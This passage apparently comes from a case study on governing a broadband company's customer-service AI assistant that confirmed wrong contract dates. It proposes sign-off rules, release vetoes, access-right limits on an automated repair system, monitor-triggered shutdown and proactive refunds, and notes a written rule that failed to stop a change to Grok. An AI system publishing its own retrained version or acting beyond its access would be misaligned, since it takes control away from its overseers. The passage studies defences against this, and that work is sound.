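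The head of customer service and the compliance officer must both agree to give the tool back. The head of customer service has a target for reducing phone calls and would be tempted to do it early, while the compliance officer has no such target. If they disagree or either doesn't reply, the tool stays off, because silence should never count as consent to removing a restriction.

The developer and the broadband company should each decide whether to approve the retrained version. The developer can check whether the repair has harmed its other customers, and the broadband company can check whether the new version gives the right month on 2,000 of its own chats. The developer's safety group can block the release, and only the chief executive can overrule it, in writing. The broadband company would have little choice if the developer switched off the old version the day it released the new one,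 so the contract should keep the old version available for a fixed period, say 60 days, unless it has become dangerous. In that case, the developer's on-call staff can withdraw it at once, and the broadband company relies on its human staff.

The repair system may propose any of these changes, and it may make those the company has approved in advance. It may not vote on a retrained version or publish one. The company should enforce these limits through the system's access rights, since xAI's written rule didn't stop the change to Grok.

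If the head of customer service is ill, a named deputy decides in her place. If the monitor raises a serious alert and neither responds within an hour, the duty manager can take the whole assistant offline until one of them responds.

The company also needs to tell the customers who have already paid a fee. They have no reason to suspect the assistant, because the bill looks like an ordinary charge for leaving early. The company can compare its chat logs with its contract records from April onwards, find everyone who cancelled after the assistant confirmed a wrong date, and refund them without waiting for a complaint. The head of customer service can order this on the day she learns of the failure, since the refunds don't depend on whether the prompt or the weights caused it.
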